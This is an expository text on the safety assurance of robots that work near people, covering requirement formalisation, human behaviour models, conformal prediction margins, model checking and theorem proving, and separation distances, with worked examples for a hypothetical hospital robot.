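Requirements in ordinary English are often ambiguous. Developers can remove some of the ambiguity by translating them into logic, which also prepares them for checking by mathematical proof. A project on robots that help people dress is one example. Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, used STPA to find 41 hazards from user errors and SHARD to find 105 from robot errors. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, started from 146 requirements based on that analysis.

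They used FRET, a NASA tool that accepts requirements in restricted English and translates them into logic. The writer has to specify which component must respond and what must be true, and can also specify when the requirement applies, and how soon and with what probability it must be met. The work took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with an expert on robot-assisted dressing. Some of the original requirements split into several and others turned out to be equivalent, which left 117 distinct requirements.

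One of the original hazards was "User obstructs path". The analysts had recommended tracking the user's position, alerting the user at a boundary "and/or" providing an emergency stop. That wording would let a developer choose just one of these. Chakraborty and colleagues split it into three requirements, of which one became:

> When potentialCollisionDetected Robot shall immediately satisfy trajectoryPaused & userReminderIssued

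A separate hazard, in which the user obstructs the path of the robot's hand, led to the same requirement. The requirement was counted once, but both records were kept so that anyone who later wants to change it can see both hazards.

The requirement's weaknesses are easier to see in the formal version. It applies only when the robot has detected a potential collision, so a robot that never noticed the user would satisfy it without pausing. Another requirement, on detection, originally specified "a high level of accuracy". This became a probability of at least 0.9, so a robot that missed one potential collision in ten would still comply. In a requirement about corrective action, "in a timely manner" became 30 seconds. Both figures came from the expert's experience of laboratory trials.

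Timing needs the same scrutiny. For the requirement that the robot stop upon losing track of the user, FRET generated a formula equivalent to

G((¬lost ∧ X lost) → X stopped) ∧ (lost → stopped)

where G means "at every step", X means "at the next step" and ¬ means "not". If tracking fails, the robot must be at a standstill at that same step. If tracking is already lost at the start, it must be at a standstill then. But the formula does not constrain the steps that follow. A robot that stopped for one step and then moved off, still unable to see the user, would satisfy it. Writing "whenever" instead of "upon" would apply the condition at every step. These are small examples of the requirement gap, the difference between what written requirements demand and what people want from the system.

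FRET can also check whether any robot could satisfy a set of requirements all at once. It found a conflict between a requirement to confirm an ambiguous or risky command immediately and two others to use several channels of communication before confirming. Chakraborty and colleagues propose a correction but do not report whether it resolved the conflict.

Such checks cannot establish that pausing is safe. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues warn that an emergency stop could itself harm someone who is partly dressed or relying on the robot for balance.

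### Is the list complete?

Guiochet accepts that no single technique finds every hazard. Analysts can show, however, that they applied every guide word to every step, or examined every command. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for STPA scenarios, partly so that reviewers can spot gaps. Such checks are good evidence that the analysts covered the whole diagram, but the diagram may leave things out. Guiochet's diagrams, for instance, do not explicitly include conditions such as poor lighting.

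Comparing the results of two searches gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. For the robotic walker, the use cases revealed 14 hazards and the sequence diagrams 13, with 11 in common. The use cases thus revealed 11 of the 13 hazards found with the sequence diagrams. If they revealed the same share of all hazards, the total would be 14 × 13/11, or about 16.5, compared with the 16 the analyst found.

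This method, which biologists use to estimate populations by catching, marking and recapturing animals, assumes that the two searches are independent. Here the same analyst did both, using related diagrams, so the estimate is probably too low. Two teams that used different methods and did not confer would give much better evidence.

A second person often finds hazards that the first analyst missed. In the dressing project, a second researcher reviewed the first one's analysis and found that it poorly covered pets and relatives, the timing of joint actions, and slow effects, such as a user becoming dependent because the robot helps too often. Translating the requirements into logic revealed that they did not adequately specify the robot's initial state. Other hazards emerge only in tests, near misses or accidents. When one does, the analysts should ask why their method missed it, because they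 may have missed others for the same reason.

Users can supply much of what engineers don't know. The spinal injuries charity told the mammography team about the physical and psychological difficulties that patients might have with positioning, so the team added comfort checks and points at which patients could report discomfort.

Bystanders are harder to recruit because they have little reason to think about the robot until it gets in their way. For the hospital fleet, the engineers could walk through a handover in a real corridor with a night nurse, a cleaner, a regular visitor and a patient on crutches. The nurse may well know that unsteady patients grab whatever is nearest, and could add leaning on the robot to the list before anyone falls.

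## Choosing a model of human behaviour

A *human model* describes what people may do. A hazard list might record that a visitor could step out of a doorway or that a patient could lean on the robot. To show that the robot can cope, engineers also have to specify how fast the visitor might move and how long the patient might lean. Every proof or simulation involving people contains a human model, because leaving out people's movements amounts to assuming that they stand still.

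There are four main kinds, and one system may combine several of them.

| Human model | What it assumes | What engineers can show with it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bounds | People stay within limits, such as a top speed, but may do anything inside them | A property holds whatever anyone does within the limits | Somebody exceeds a limit, or the robot becomes too cautious to be useful |
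| Probabilistic predictor | People move much as they did in past data, or head for likely goals | A property holds with a stated probability | People stop behaving as the data or goals suggest |
| Task or cognitive model with errors | People follow a procedure, apart from listed kinds of mistake | A property holds for the procedure and every listed mistake | Somebody makes a mistake that is not on the list |
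| Model of beliefs and goals | People act sensibly on what they want and believe | A property holds if the agent has inferred the belief or goal correctly | The agent misreads the person |

### What each kind can support

Suppose the hospital's engineers assume that nobody on the ward moves faster than 1.4 m/s, a normal walking pace. They can then prove, without knowing where anyone is going, that a robot that keeps far enough away from people will have stopped before anyone reaches it. But the proof does not cover a child running at 3 m/s.

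A probabilistic predictor gives narrower forecasts, but it needs suitable data. *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (Askarpour, 2020) points out that camera and GPS recordings may show a worker crossing a small workspace but not handing an object to a robot's gripper. Similarly, a year of recordings from hospital corridors would show little about how patients take a water jug.

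Task models suit the handover better because they break it into steps, such as gripping the jug, letting go of the robot and moving clear. By default they describe people doing the job correctly, so analysts have to add the mistakes. One classification that Askarpour reviews has eight basic types, including omitting a step, repeating it and doing it too late. If the patient omits letting go of the robot, the leaning hazard arises. The number of cases grows quickly, though. If each of six steps can be done correctly or with one of eight mistakes, one person can carry out the handover in 9⁶, or about 530,000, ways. Cognitive models also represent the memory and reasoning behind mistakes, such as trusting the robot too much. They are usually so detailed that engineers must simplify them heavily before a computer can check every case.

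A proof may also contain a human model that is easy to overlook. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) proved safety properties for a simulated air taxi flown by a pilot and a software copilot. One of their assumptions was that the pilot responds whenever the software reports an unreliable sensor. They left late and missing responses to future work, so the proof does not cover a distracted pilot. They suggested enforcing some assumptions through the controls, which is much more reliable than expecting the pilot to remember them. For example, the option to abort a landing could be greyed out except during the landing phase.

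Models of beliefs and goals can explain behaviour that speed and direction cannot. For example, a visitor may step in front of a robot because she thinks it has seen her. Kambhampati suggests treating a person whom the agent only partly understands as a set of possible people. The hospital robot could then plan for both a visitor who has noticed it and one who hasn't. But there is little evidence on how often an agent would infer such beliefs correctly in a corridor. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 tests of this kind of reasoning and found that most use static text and that even newer tests with video lack live interaction. For now, a robot should use inferred beliefs only as a reason to slow down, because wrongly inferring that a visitor has seen it could injure her, while the opposite mistake would delay the robot by a few seconds.

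### The robot that cannot move

Worst-case bounds give the strongest guarantee, but they can rule out every path the robot could take. Suppose a visitor is standing against the wall of a corridor 2.4 m wide. At 1.4 m/s she could reach any point within 2.8 m in two seconds, which covers the whole width. If the robot rejects every path she might step into, it cannot pass her. Roboticists call this the *freezing robot problem*.

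A frozen robot can still cause harm. It may delay medicine or block a patient's way, and staff who tire of waiting may override it. A cautious robot that keeps moving can also fail in a crowd. *CoopUQ* (2026) describes 48 trials of two small robots among pedestrians and reports that a robot could hit a nearby wall when people surrounded it and took up the free space.

Engineers can make a robot more useful by having its predictor rule out unlikely human movements, but each one they rule out weakens the safety guarantee. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested a robot with up to five people in a room measuring 9.6 by 5.4 metres. The forecasts of where people might go filled most of the free space, which made the robot too cautious. The researchers therefore changed the predictor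 so that it almost ruled out fast movement by anyone standing still. This helped the robot move, but people waiting for a lift do set off suddenly when the doors open. The researchers also saw near misses, which they attributed to inaccurate tracking and to differences between modelled and real behaviour. Engineers who make a change like this have to defend it in the safety argument as an assumption about people.

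### Forecasts that widen when people do something unexpected

Another approach is to make the forecast narrow while people behave predictably and wider when they don't. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, did this for a small drone flying near a walking person. Their predictor gives each action u that a person might take in situation x the probability

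P(u | x) = exp(βQ(x, u)) / Σ exp(βQ(x, u′))

where Q measures how well an action serves the person's presumed goal and the sum runs over all the available actions u′. The number β expresses confidence in the model. If β is high, the person will almost certainly take the best action for that goal. If it is zero, all actions are equally likely.

Suppose a visitor seems to be heading for the lift and can go straight on, turn left, turn right or stop. Going straight on scores 0 and the other actions score −1. With β = 3, going straight on has a probability of 0.87 and each other action has a probability of 0.04. With β = 0, each action has a probability of 0.25. A robot that initially assigns equal probability to these two values of β predicts that the visitor will go straight on with probability 0.56.

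She turns left. A left turn was about six times as likely under β = 0 as under β = 3, so the robot's belief in β = 3 falls from 50% to 15%. It now predicts a 34% chance that her next step is straight on and a 22% chance of each alternative. The robot doesn't know why she turned, but it leaves more room on both sides than before.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them beside a simulated drone. In one set-up, people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's map. The drone that adjusted β almost always kept a safe distance. It also stayed further from people and arrived sooner than drones with β fixed high or low. When people walked to a goal that was not in the drone's model, all three drones kept similar distances, but the one that adjusted β arrived several seconds sooner.

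The drone can widen its forecast only after somebody has done something unexpected, which is too late if a visitor steps out 0.3 m ahead. The forecast also has a maximum width, set by the lowest value of β. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022), which builds on the same idea, engineers choose this value according to how much variation they want to guard against.

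Engineers must also choose an acceptable chance of collision. Fisac and colleagues used 1%, but they applied this limit to the riskiest single moment on a path instead of the whole path. A path with a 1% risk at each of ten moments would pass, although its total risk could be almost 10%. They acknowledge that this is optimistic and rely on the drone to replan as new forecasts arrive.

### Conformal prediction

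Engineers can also set a safety margin from the errors that a predictor has made in the past. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for doing this that works with any predictor. For the hospital robots, with a target of 5% misses, it has five steps:

1. Record 99 encounters that played no part in training the predictor.
2. For each encounter, find the greatest distance between the person's predicted and actual positions.
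3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
4. Multiply 99 + 1 by 0.95 and round up if necessary, which gives 95. Take the 95th smallest error, say 0.6 m.
5. Keep the robot at least 0.6 m further from each predicted position than it would need to be if the prediction were perfect.

If the next encounter is of the same kind as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all the errors. In 95 of those places it is no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error, so a margin of that size is large enough with a probability of at least 95%. The argument holds even if the predictor is poor, but the margin is then larger.

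But 95% is not very reassuring on a busy hospital ward, where 200 encounters a day would mean 10 misses a day. A miss doesn't always cause a collision, since the person may have moved away from the robot or the robot may brake in time. Engineers would need to estimate how often a miss leads to a serious injury to relate the miss rate to the claim of one per million robot-hours.

Reducing the target to 0.1% would mean one miss every five days but require at least 999 recorded encounters. With only 99, the lowest target that gives a finite margin is 1%, and that margin is the largest recorded error. For any lower target, the formula requires an error beyond the end of the list, so the margin is infinite.

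The 95% is also an average over all the sets of 99 encounters that the engineers might have recorded. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, give the formula for how far the coverage from a single set can vary from that average. The formula gives roughly a one in ten chance that people will exceed the margin in more than 8% of encounters, which would be over 16 misses a day.

What the percentage applies to also matters. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, allowed a 5% chance of error for each person at each of five moments. To guarantee that the robot avoids everyone throughout, they have to add these chances together. With ten people the total is 250%, so nothing is guaranteed. The robot reached its goal without a collision in at least 96% of simulated runs with ten people, but this is a test result and does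 not follow from the guarantee. Taking the largest error in each encounter, as in step 2, avoids adding up the chances across moments.

### When people respond to the robot

The guarantee applies only if new encounters resemble the recorded ones, and adding the margin can change how people behave. Suppose the engineers record people around a robot that passes close by, and many of them step aside. When the engineers add the 0.6 m margin, the robot swings wide and people stop stepping aside. The 99 recorded encounters then no longer represent what happens on the ward, which statisticians call a *distribution shift*. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem, because the right margin depends on how people move and their movements depend on the margin.

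Binny and Dixit showed in simulations of vehicles that a safety margin can be too large as well as too small. With two vehicles and a target of 15% misses, a margin calculated once from the initial data was far too large. Only 0.3% of predictions missed, but the vehicles sometimes reached a deadlock, and 90.5% of runs succeeded. When they repeatedly collected new data, retrained the predictor and recalculated the margin, 97% of runs succeeded. However, the smaller margin led to three collisions in 200 runs, compared with none for the larger one.

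With three vehicles and a target miss rate of 10%, the margin calculated once was much too small, and 40.4% of predictions missed. Recalculating the margin repeatedly reduced the miss rate to 11.0%, and retraining the predictor as well reduced it to 7.1%. However, when the researchers continued recalculating without retraining, the margins began to change again.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues sought a guarantee that holds during the updates as well as after them. Their method starts with a margin large enough to be safe and reduces it in stages. At each stage, it adds an allowance for how people might respond to the next change. If r is the current margin, q is the margin that the latest data support and q is no larger than r, the new margin is

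r′ = (q + κr) / (1 + κ)

where κ limits how far people's movements can shift for each metre of change in the margin. Suppose a hospital robot starts with a margin of 2.0 m, the data support 0.8 m, and κ is 0.25. The new margin is (0.8 + 0.5) / 1.25 = 1.04 m. The extra 0.24 m is exactly κ times the reduction of 0.96 m. If the next batch of data still supports 0.8 m, the margin falls to about 0.85 m.

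The method was tested on a simulated car and a pedestrian who moved away from it, using a predictor designed to ignore this reaction. With margins based only on the original data, the share of encounters in which the pedestrian stayed within the margin fell almost to zero, against a target of 90%. The method met the target, but it requires a value for κ and a starting margin that is already safe. In a hospital, κ would have to cover the patient who reacts most strongly to the robot, and nobody has measured how strong that reaction is.

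Huang and colleagues instead recalculate the margin while the robot is moving, by simulating how people would react to its current plan. With ten simulated people, 93% of forecasts stayed within the margin, compared with 85% when the researchers had calculated the margin from crowds without a robot. Both figures were above the guaranteed 75%, and robots using the two methods completed almost the same share of runs without a collision (98% and 99%). In this test, accounting for people's reactions made the forecasts more reliable but did not make the robot measurably safer.

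A third method continually adjusts the margin, increasing it after a miss and reducing it after a run of successes. This can bring back the freezing problem. In *CoCoNav*, Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier planner of this type in a simulated crowd of eight people walking towards the robot. The earlier planner took 102 seconds on average and never reached its goal within the time limit. Their own planner took 39 seconds and succeeded in nine runs out of ten. It treats the margins as strong preferences when it plans a path, then checks the path against them before moving.

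Their guarantee limits how often the robot comes too close to someone in the long run, so it would allow this to happen often on one day if it happened rarely on others. The limit also rises with every moment in which the robot fails to detect someone or finds no action that passes the check. Such moments could be common in a packed corridor.

People's behaviour can also change for reasons unrelated to the robot, such as when visiting hours fill the corridors with people who don't know the building. *When Environments Shift* (2026) proposes measuring something observable, such as traffic density, and generating synthetic data to match it, while allowing for differences between the synthetic and real data. More simply, a hospital could collect separate data during visiting hours and use a different margin for them.

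Almost all of these results come from simulations, in which programmers decided how people or vehicles would react. The results show that a margin calculated once can fail badly, but not how large the effect would be among real patients. To measure that, the hospital would have to record new encounters after every substantial change to the robots' behaviour.

### The agent's model and the assessor's model

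Assuring an agent usually involves two models of human behaviour. The agent uses one to decide what to do. The assessor, who judges whether the agent is safe, uses the other to set limits on people's behaviour in a proof or to control the people in a simulation. If the two models are the same, the simulated people behave exactly as the agent predicts, and the test cannot show where the predictions are wrong.

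Huang and colleagues tested a robot that predicted people's reactions using ORCA, a standard program in which everyone helps to avoid collisions. They also used ORCA to control the simulated people in the tests. One round of recalculating the margin worked about as well as three or ten. They attribute this to using ORCA for both purposes and expect that real people would require more rounds.

Suppose the hospital's robots and its simulator both use a model in which visitors step aside. A million simulated encounters without a collision would not show what happens when a visitor is reading her phone and does not step aside. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that some pedestrians yield to a robot while others carry on. Yet in many of the simulated environments used to train robots, the crowds ignore the robot or always respond in the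 same way.

The assessor's model should therefore cover a wider range of human behaviour than the agent's. It should include people who ignore the robot, misjudge it or deliberately test it, in proportions based on observation where possible. A different team should build it from different recordings, because two models trained on the same data are likely to have the same gaps. But the assessor must not assume that everyone will try to be hit, because no useful robot could pass such a test.

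### People whom the data under-represent

The most serious gaps may concern people who seldom appear in the training recordings. Guo and colleagues trained their predictor on ETH/UCY, a widely used collection of pedestrian recordings from city streets and a university campus. People with walking frames, drip stands or wheelchairs are far more common in a hospital than in those places. The planner also represented each person as a circle 0.5 m across, but a wheelchair is usually over a metre long, so a robot could keep the right distance from the circle and still hit the footrests.

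An overall error rate can hide such failures. Suppose 8 of the ward's 200 daily encounters involve wheelchair users. If the margin is too small in all 8 and in 2 of the other 192, there are 10 misses in total, which is the 5% that the engineers aimed for. The miss rate would be 100% for wheelchair users and about 1% for everyone else. The hospital's claim that no group is at greater risk from the robots than from careful porters could then easily be false.

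One remedy is to calculate a separate margin for each group. For a 5% target, this takes at least 19 recorded encounters with the group, and with exactly 19 the margin is the largest of the errors. The hospital could collect these in a few days for wheelchair users, but it might take months for blind visitors or for children visiting relatives on adult wards. Wheelchair users are also a broad group, since patients who wheel themselves move differently from those pushed by a porter.

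The robot also has to recognise which group a person belongs to. When it is unsure, it should use the largest margin for any group the person might belong to. If there are too few recordings, engineers can use worst-case bounds instead, such as assuming that any child in sight may run at 3 m/s in any direction.

But extra caution can burden the people it is meant to protect. A robot that stops whenever it sees a wheelchair may block a corridor, leaving enough room for a walking visitor to squeeze past but not for a wheelchair user. The engineers should therefore test with wheelchair users both whether the robot avoids hitting them and whether it leaves them room to pass.

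## Proving properties of decisions and motion

A proof about a robot covers every case that its model allows, even combinations that nobody thought to test, but it applies only if the model's assumptions hold, including those about people. Engineers may want to prove properties of a robot's decisions, such as when it lets go of a jug, and of its motion, such as whether it can stop in time. A computer can often check decisions by searching a limited number of distinct situations one by one. Proofs about motion need algebra because they must cover infinitely many positions and speeds.

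### Searching every state

*Model checking* is an exhaustive search of a finite model. Engineers list a system's possible states and the steps between them, and they write the property in logic. A program then follows every possible step from the starting state until it finds no new states. If it reaches a state that violates the property, it prints the steps that led there, known as a counterexample. Gordon's program for agents that change their own plans used model checking to recheck every reachable state after a change.

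The handover in which a patient leans on the hospital robot is a small example. The gripper is full or empty, the patient is touching the robot or not, and the wheels are still or turning, which gives eight states. The patient can touch the robot or let go at any time. The robot releases the jug when she pulls on it and may drive off once the gripper is empty. The property to prove is that the wheels never turn while she is touching the robot.

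The program finds a violation in three steps: she takes hold of the jug, the robot releases it, and the robot drives off with her hand still on the robot. The engineers add a rule that the robot may start only when nobody is touching it. The program then finds another violation, in which the robot starts correctly and she reaches out and touches it as it leaves. No rule about starting can prevent this, so the engineers could either add a rule about stopping or settle for the weaker property that the wheels never *start* turning while somebody is touching the robot. The program confirms that this weaker property holds for every step from the six states the model can reach.

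The proof shows that the robot in this model never drives away while a person has a hand on it, in whatever order the person touches it, pulls it and lets go. Whether the touch sensor would detect a light touch remains unproved, because the modelled robot always detects correctly whether somebody is touching it.

### Choosing well on the basis of beliefs

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) applies model checking to a robot that tries to protect people. The robot's "consequence engine" simulates every available action, predicts what would happen to everyone nearby and filters out the worse actions. An earlier version gave each individual a score of 0 for being safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into a hole. If some actions left the human safer than others, the engine kept only those safest for the human. The robot could therefore get in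 someone's way, or bump into them, to keep them out of the hole.

In experiments with that version, small robots played the humans. When one "human" headed for the hole, the robot diverted it every time. When there were two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. These results depended on noise and on who moved first, so they are weak evidence of whether the engine chose correctly.

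Dennis and colleagues rewrote the engine in a form that a model checker could search directly, without a separate model of the software. They placed a robot and two humans on a 5 × 5 grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The researchers could not prove that nobody ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human who needed help. They did prove the following for each human:

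> If the robot believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that the human has fallen into the hole.

A belief here is a statement stored in the robot's program. The theorem does not guarantee that the humans stay safe. When the researchers calculated probabilities for the same grid, human 1 never fell into the hole, but human 2 did with a probability of about 0.72. The robot always moved first to the far corner, the safe square closest to its goal, which put the hole between it and human 2. The theorem still held because it applies only when the robot has a safe path.

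The researchers also checked the engine outside the grid, with four unnamed actions. Each action could have any combination of four bad outcomes: a human or the robot falling into the hole, and a human or the robot being in a collision. That makes 16 possibilities per action and 16⁴ = 65,536 cases in total. In every case, the engine selected an action that it predicted would put a human in the hole only if it predicted the same for all the other actions.

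This proves that the engine applies its priorities correctly to its predictions, but not that the predictions are true. A hospital robot with such an engine might predict that a seated patient will stay seated, and drive close past her chair. If she stands up and the robot knocks her over, the theorem still holds, because the engine chose the best action given its prediction. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the engine depends on its simulator. The engine also looks only one action ahead, so it could choose a harmless action that leaves only harmful ones for the next step, and it relies on someone else to decide its priorities.

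The proof is still useful because it rules out a robot that recognises a danger and ignores it. After an accident, investigators could concentrate on what the robot had perceived and predicted.

### Computing the chance of a bad state

*Probabilistic model checking* attaches a probability to each uncertain step and computes the chance of reaching a particular state. For example, the hospital's engineers might assume that a patient is leaning on the robot at the end of 1 in 100 handovers, that the touch sensor misses her 1 time in 50, and that driving off then causes a serious injury 1 time in 200. The chance of a serious injury per handover is then 1/100 × 1/50 × 1/200, or one in a million. If each robot makes two handovers an hour, that comes to two serious injuries per million robot-hours, which is twice the hospital's limit even before the engineers count other hazards.

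The program would compute this figure correctly, but the three inputs are guesses, and multiplying them is valid only if they are independent. A frail patient may lean too lightly for the sensor to detect and also be more likely to break a bone when she falls, in which case the true risk is higher than the computed figure. The engineers could give frail patients their own branch of the model, but they would need data on those patients.

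Programs are more useful when a model also contains choices that nobody can assign a probability to. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) models a workshop cell that a worker shares with a robot arm and a welder. In its example, the worker has a 10% chance of entering while the machines are active, the range finder misses the worker 5% of the time, and an undetected entry has a 20% chance of causing an accident. The model does not specify which of several possible actions comes next, and the program can find the order of events that makes an accident most likely.

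A model can give a precise probability that is badly wrong. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) describes a humanoid robot that hands parts to somebody assembling a table. The robot lets go only when its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling on it. The researchers guessed that each sensor was right 95% of the time, and their model gave a success rate of 99.9995%. In a more detailed simulation, only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded, mainly because the robot sometimes dropped the object, which the model did not allow for. In trials with ten volunteers, 88 of 100 handovers succeeded.

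Putting the error rates from the trials into the model barely changed its answer. The robot in the model kept taking new readings for up to 100 seconds, so one wrong reading hardly mattered. But the researchers had measured failures per handover, not per reading. They changed the model so that each sensor took one reading, then added dropped objects and a rare software crash. The success rate became

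(1 − 0.002) × (1 − 0.020) × (1 − 0.071) × (1 − 0.031) ≈ 0.880

where the terms stand for the crash, the grip, the pressure sensor and the location sensor.

Webster and colleagues treat the match with the 88% success rate from the trials as evidence that the methods support each other. That evidence is weaker because the model's last three rates came from the same 100 handovers that produced the 88%. The comparison was more useful for exposing mistakes in the model, such as the repeated readings.

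A more important requirement for safety was that the robot should not let go if the person is not ready. In the model, the probability of meeting this requirement was 1. But the volunteers were ready in all 100 trials, so the researchers could not measure how often the sensors wrongly report that someone is ready, and they set that rate to zero. The result therefore does not show whether the robot would keep hold of the jug if a hospital patient touched it before she could hold it.

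### Proofs about continuous motion

*Theorem proving* derives a property from axioms and rules of logic, and a computer checks each step. Because the proof uses symbols instead of particular numbers, it can cover every speed and braking strength.

A robot driving straight at a wall makes a small example. It is a distance d from the wall, moves at speed v and brakes at a constant rate b. The claim is that if d is greater than v²/(2b) when it starts to brake, it never hits the wall. After t seconds of braking:

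- the distance left is d − vt + bt²/2
- the distance it still needs is (v − bt)²/(2b), which equals v²/(2b) − vt + bt²/2.

The distance left and the distance needed to stop fall by the same amount, so the distance left stays greater until the robot stops. A condition like this, which the motion can never break, is called an *invariant*.

A real controller makes a new decision many times a second, so the proof shows that the invariant is true at the start and that no permitted decision can make it false before the next decision. The invariant therefore holds for as long as the robot runs.

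*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves a series of such properties for wheeled robots that drive along curves. The proofs use KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion. The stronger guarantees need more assumptions about obstacles. The distances below come from applying the paper's formulas to the hospital robot at 1.0 m/s, assuming that it does not speed up during its 0.2 s delay.

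| Property | What the proof guarantees | Assumption about people and objects | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | The robot never hits anything | Nothing else moves | 0.45 m |
| Passive safety | The robot is at rest before any contact | Nobody moves faster than 1.6 m/s | 1.57 m |
| Passive friendly safety | The robot is at rest before any contact and leaves others room to stop | Nobody moves faster than 1.6 m/s, and everyone can react within 0.5 s and slow down by at least 2 m/s² | 3.01 m |

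For passive safety, the required distance is

v²/(2b) + εv + V(ε + v/b)

where ε is the robot's delay and V is the top speed of a person. The last term is how far someone can walk before the robot has stopped. Passive friendly safety adds Vτ + V²/(2b₀), the distance that a person needs to react and stop, where τ is their reaction time and b₀ is how quickly they can slow down. If the robot could still be accelerating during its delay, every distance would be longer. At 1 m/s², for example, the distance for static safety would rise from 0.45 m to 0.58 m.

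Passive safety allows the robot to stop right in front of a porter hurrying along with a heavy trolley. Passive friendly safety prevents this, but it guarantees only that the porter has room to stop, not that he will. A visitor reading her phone may not react within half a second, and a patient on crutches may not be able to slow down that quickly. Mitsch and colleagues consider the other party to blame if they have room to stop and do not. The hospital's claim covers injuries regardless of fault, so this proof would not be enough to support it.

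They also proved *passive orientation safety*, a property for robots that cannot see all around them. The robot must always be able to stop within the area it can see, but it is not responsible for anyone who runs into it from outside that area. The property suits traffic lanes better than hospital wards, where a patient may back into a robot without knowing it is there.

Other versions of the proofs allow for errors in the robot's measured position and speed, and for brakes that respond imperfectly. Because a robot that never moved would satisfy every safety property, the researchers also proved that the robot can reach its goal and cross intersections under stated conditions.

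These results are all theorems about a model of the controller and its surroundings. The robot's software could still contain a bug, and the floor could be more slippery than the model assumes. Mitsch and colleagues say that a proof cannot show whether its model is realistic, though a machine-checked monitor can compare the model with reality while the robot runs.

### Where people and robots could get to

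Another way to check passive safety is to work out everywhere the person and the robot could be. The *reachable set* of a system at a given time contains every state it could be in by then, given any starting state that fits the measurements and any behaviour the assumptions allow. If a visitor is standing still and can move at up to 1.6 m/s in any direction, the area she could reach in 0.7 s is a disc with a radius of 1.12 m, plus a margin for her body and measurement error. A robot that is about to brake can reach only a strip 0.45 m long, plus its own length and width. If the two areas never overlap before the robot stops, it cannot touch her while it is moving.

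It is usually impossible to compute the exact reachable set of a robot arm or a human body. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a larger set that is certain to contain it. If the robot's larger set and the human's don't overlap, contact is impossible under the method's assumptions. An overlap may be a false alarm. The method encloses each body part and each section of the robot in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, and checks for overlaps in each successive short time interval.

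The proof assumes that errors and delays in measuring the person's pose stay within known limits, that the robot follows its commands closely enough, and that no part of the person approaches faster than 1.6 m/s. That speed comes from ISO 13855, a machine-safety standard, and is slightly above the ordinary walking pace of 1.4 m/s. But a patient snatching at a falling jug can easily move her hand faster. In the experiments, a motion-tracking system measured people's positions. The researchers say that laser scanners or depth cameras would also work, but the hospital would have to show that the errors stay within the limits on a crowded ward.

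### The protective separation distance

Standards for industrial robots that work near people reduce this reasoning to a single worst case, in which the person walks straight at the robot. The calculation comes from a 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, describe how the 2025 edition of the main robot standard, ISO 10218, absorbed it. The robot must stay at least a *protective separation distance* from the person or be at a standstill. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out the terms:

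S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, T_r is the robot's reaction time, and T_s and S_s are its braking time and braking distance. C, the intrusion distance, is how far a hand or foot can reach towards the robot before the sensors detect it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

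The hospital robot takes 0.2 s to react and 1.0/2 = 0.5 s to brake, so a person has 0.7 s in which to approach. The terms are:

- the person's movement, 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 m
- the robot's movement during its delay, 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.20 m
- the robot's braking distance, 1.0²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 m
- an allowance for intrusion and measurement error, 0.30 m.

The total is 1.87 m. Without the allowance it is 1.57 m, the same as the distance for passive safety, because both calculations assume the same worst case.

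The person's movement makes up 60% of the total. Doubling the braking strength would reduce the distance to about 1.35 m, mostly by giving the person less time to approach. The assumed walking speed matters just as much. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* used 0.8 m/s because its workspace was small. Assuming 0.8 m/s in the hospital would shorten the distance by 0.56 m, but anybody walking down a corridor at a normal pace would exceed that speed.

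Engineers can also solve the formula for the highest safe speed at each distance, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does. The hospital robot could move at up to 1.0 m/s when a person is 1.87 m away and up to 0.35 m/s when they are 1.0 m away. It would have to stop at 0.62 m, which would make handing someone a jug very difficult.

For tasks like this, the standards allow contact if the force, pressure or energy stays below set limits. Thumm and colleagues use reachable sets to prove that, whenever contact is possible, the moving part of the robot has too little energy to injure the body part it might hit. The limits depend on whether the robot could trap the person against something, because people can withstand up to 20 times as much force when they are free to move away. The proof needs injury data and assumes that people do not move into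 the robot in a way that hurts them. The hospital would have to check whether the limits protect frail patients.

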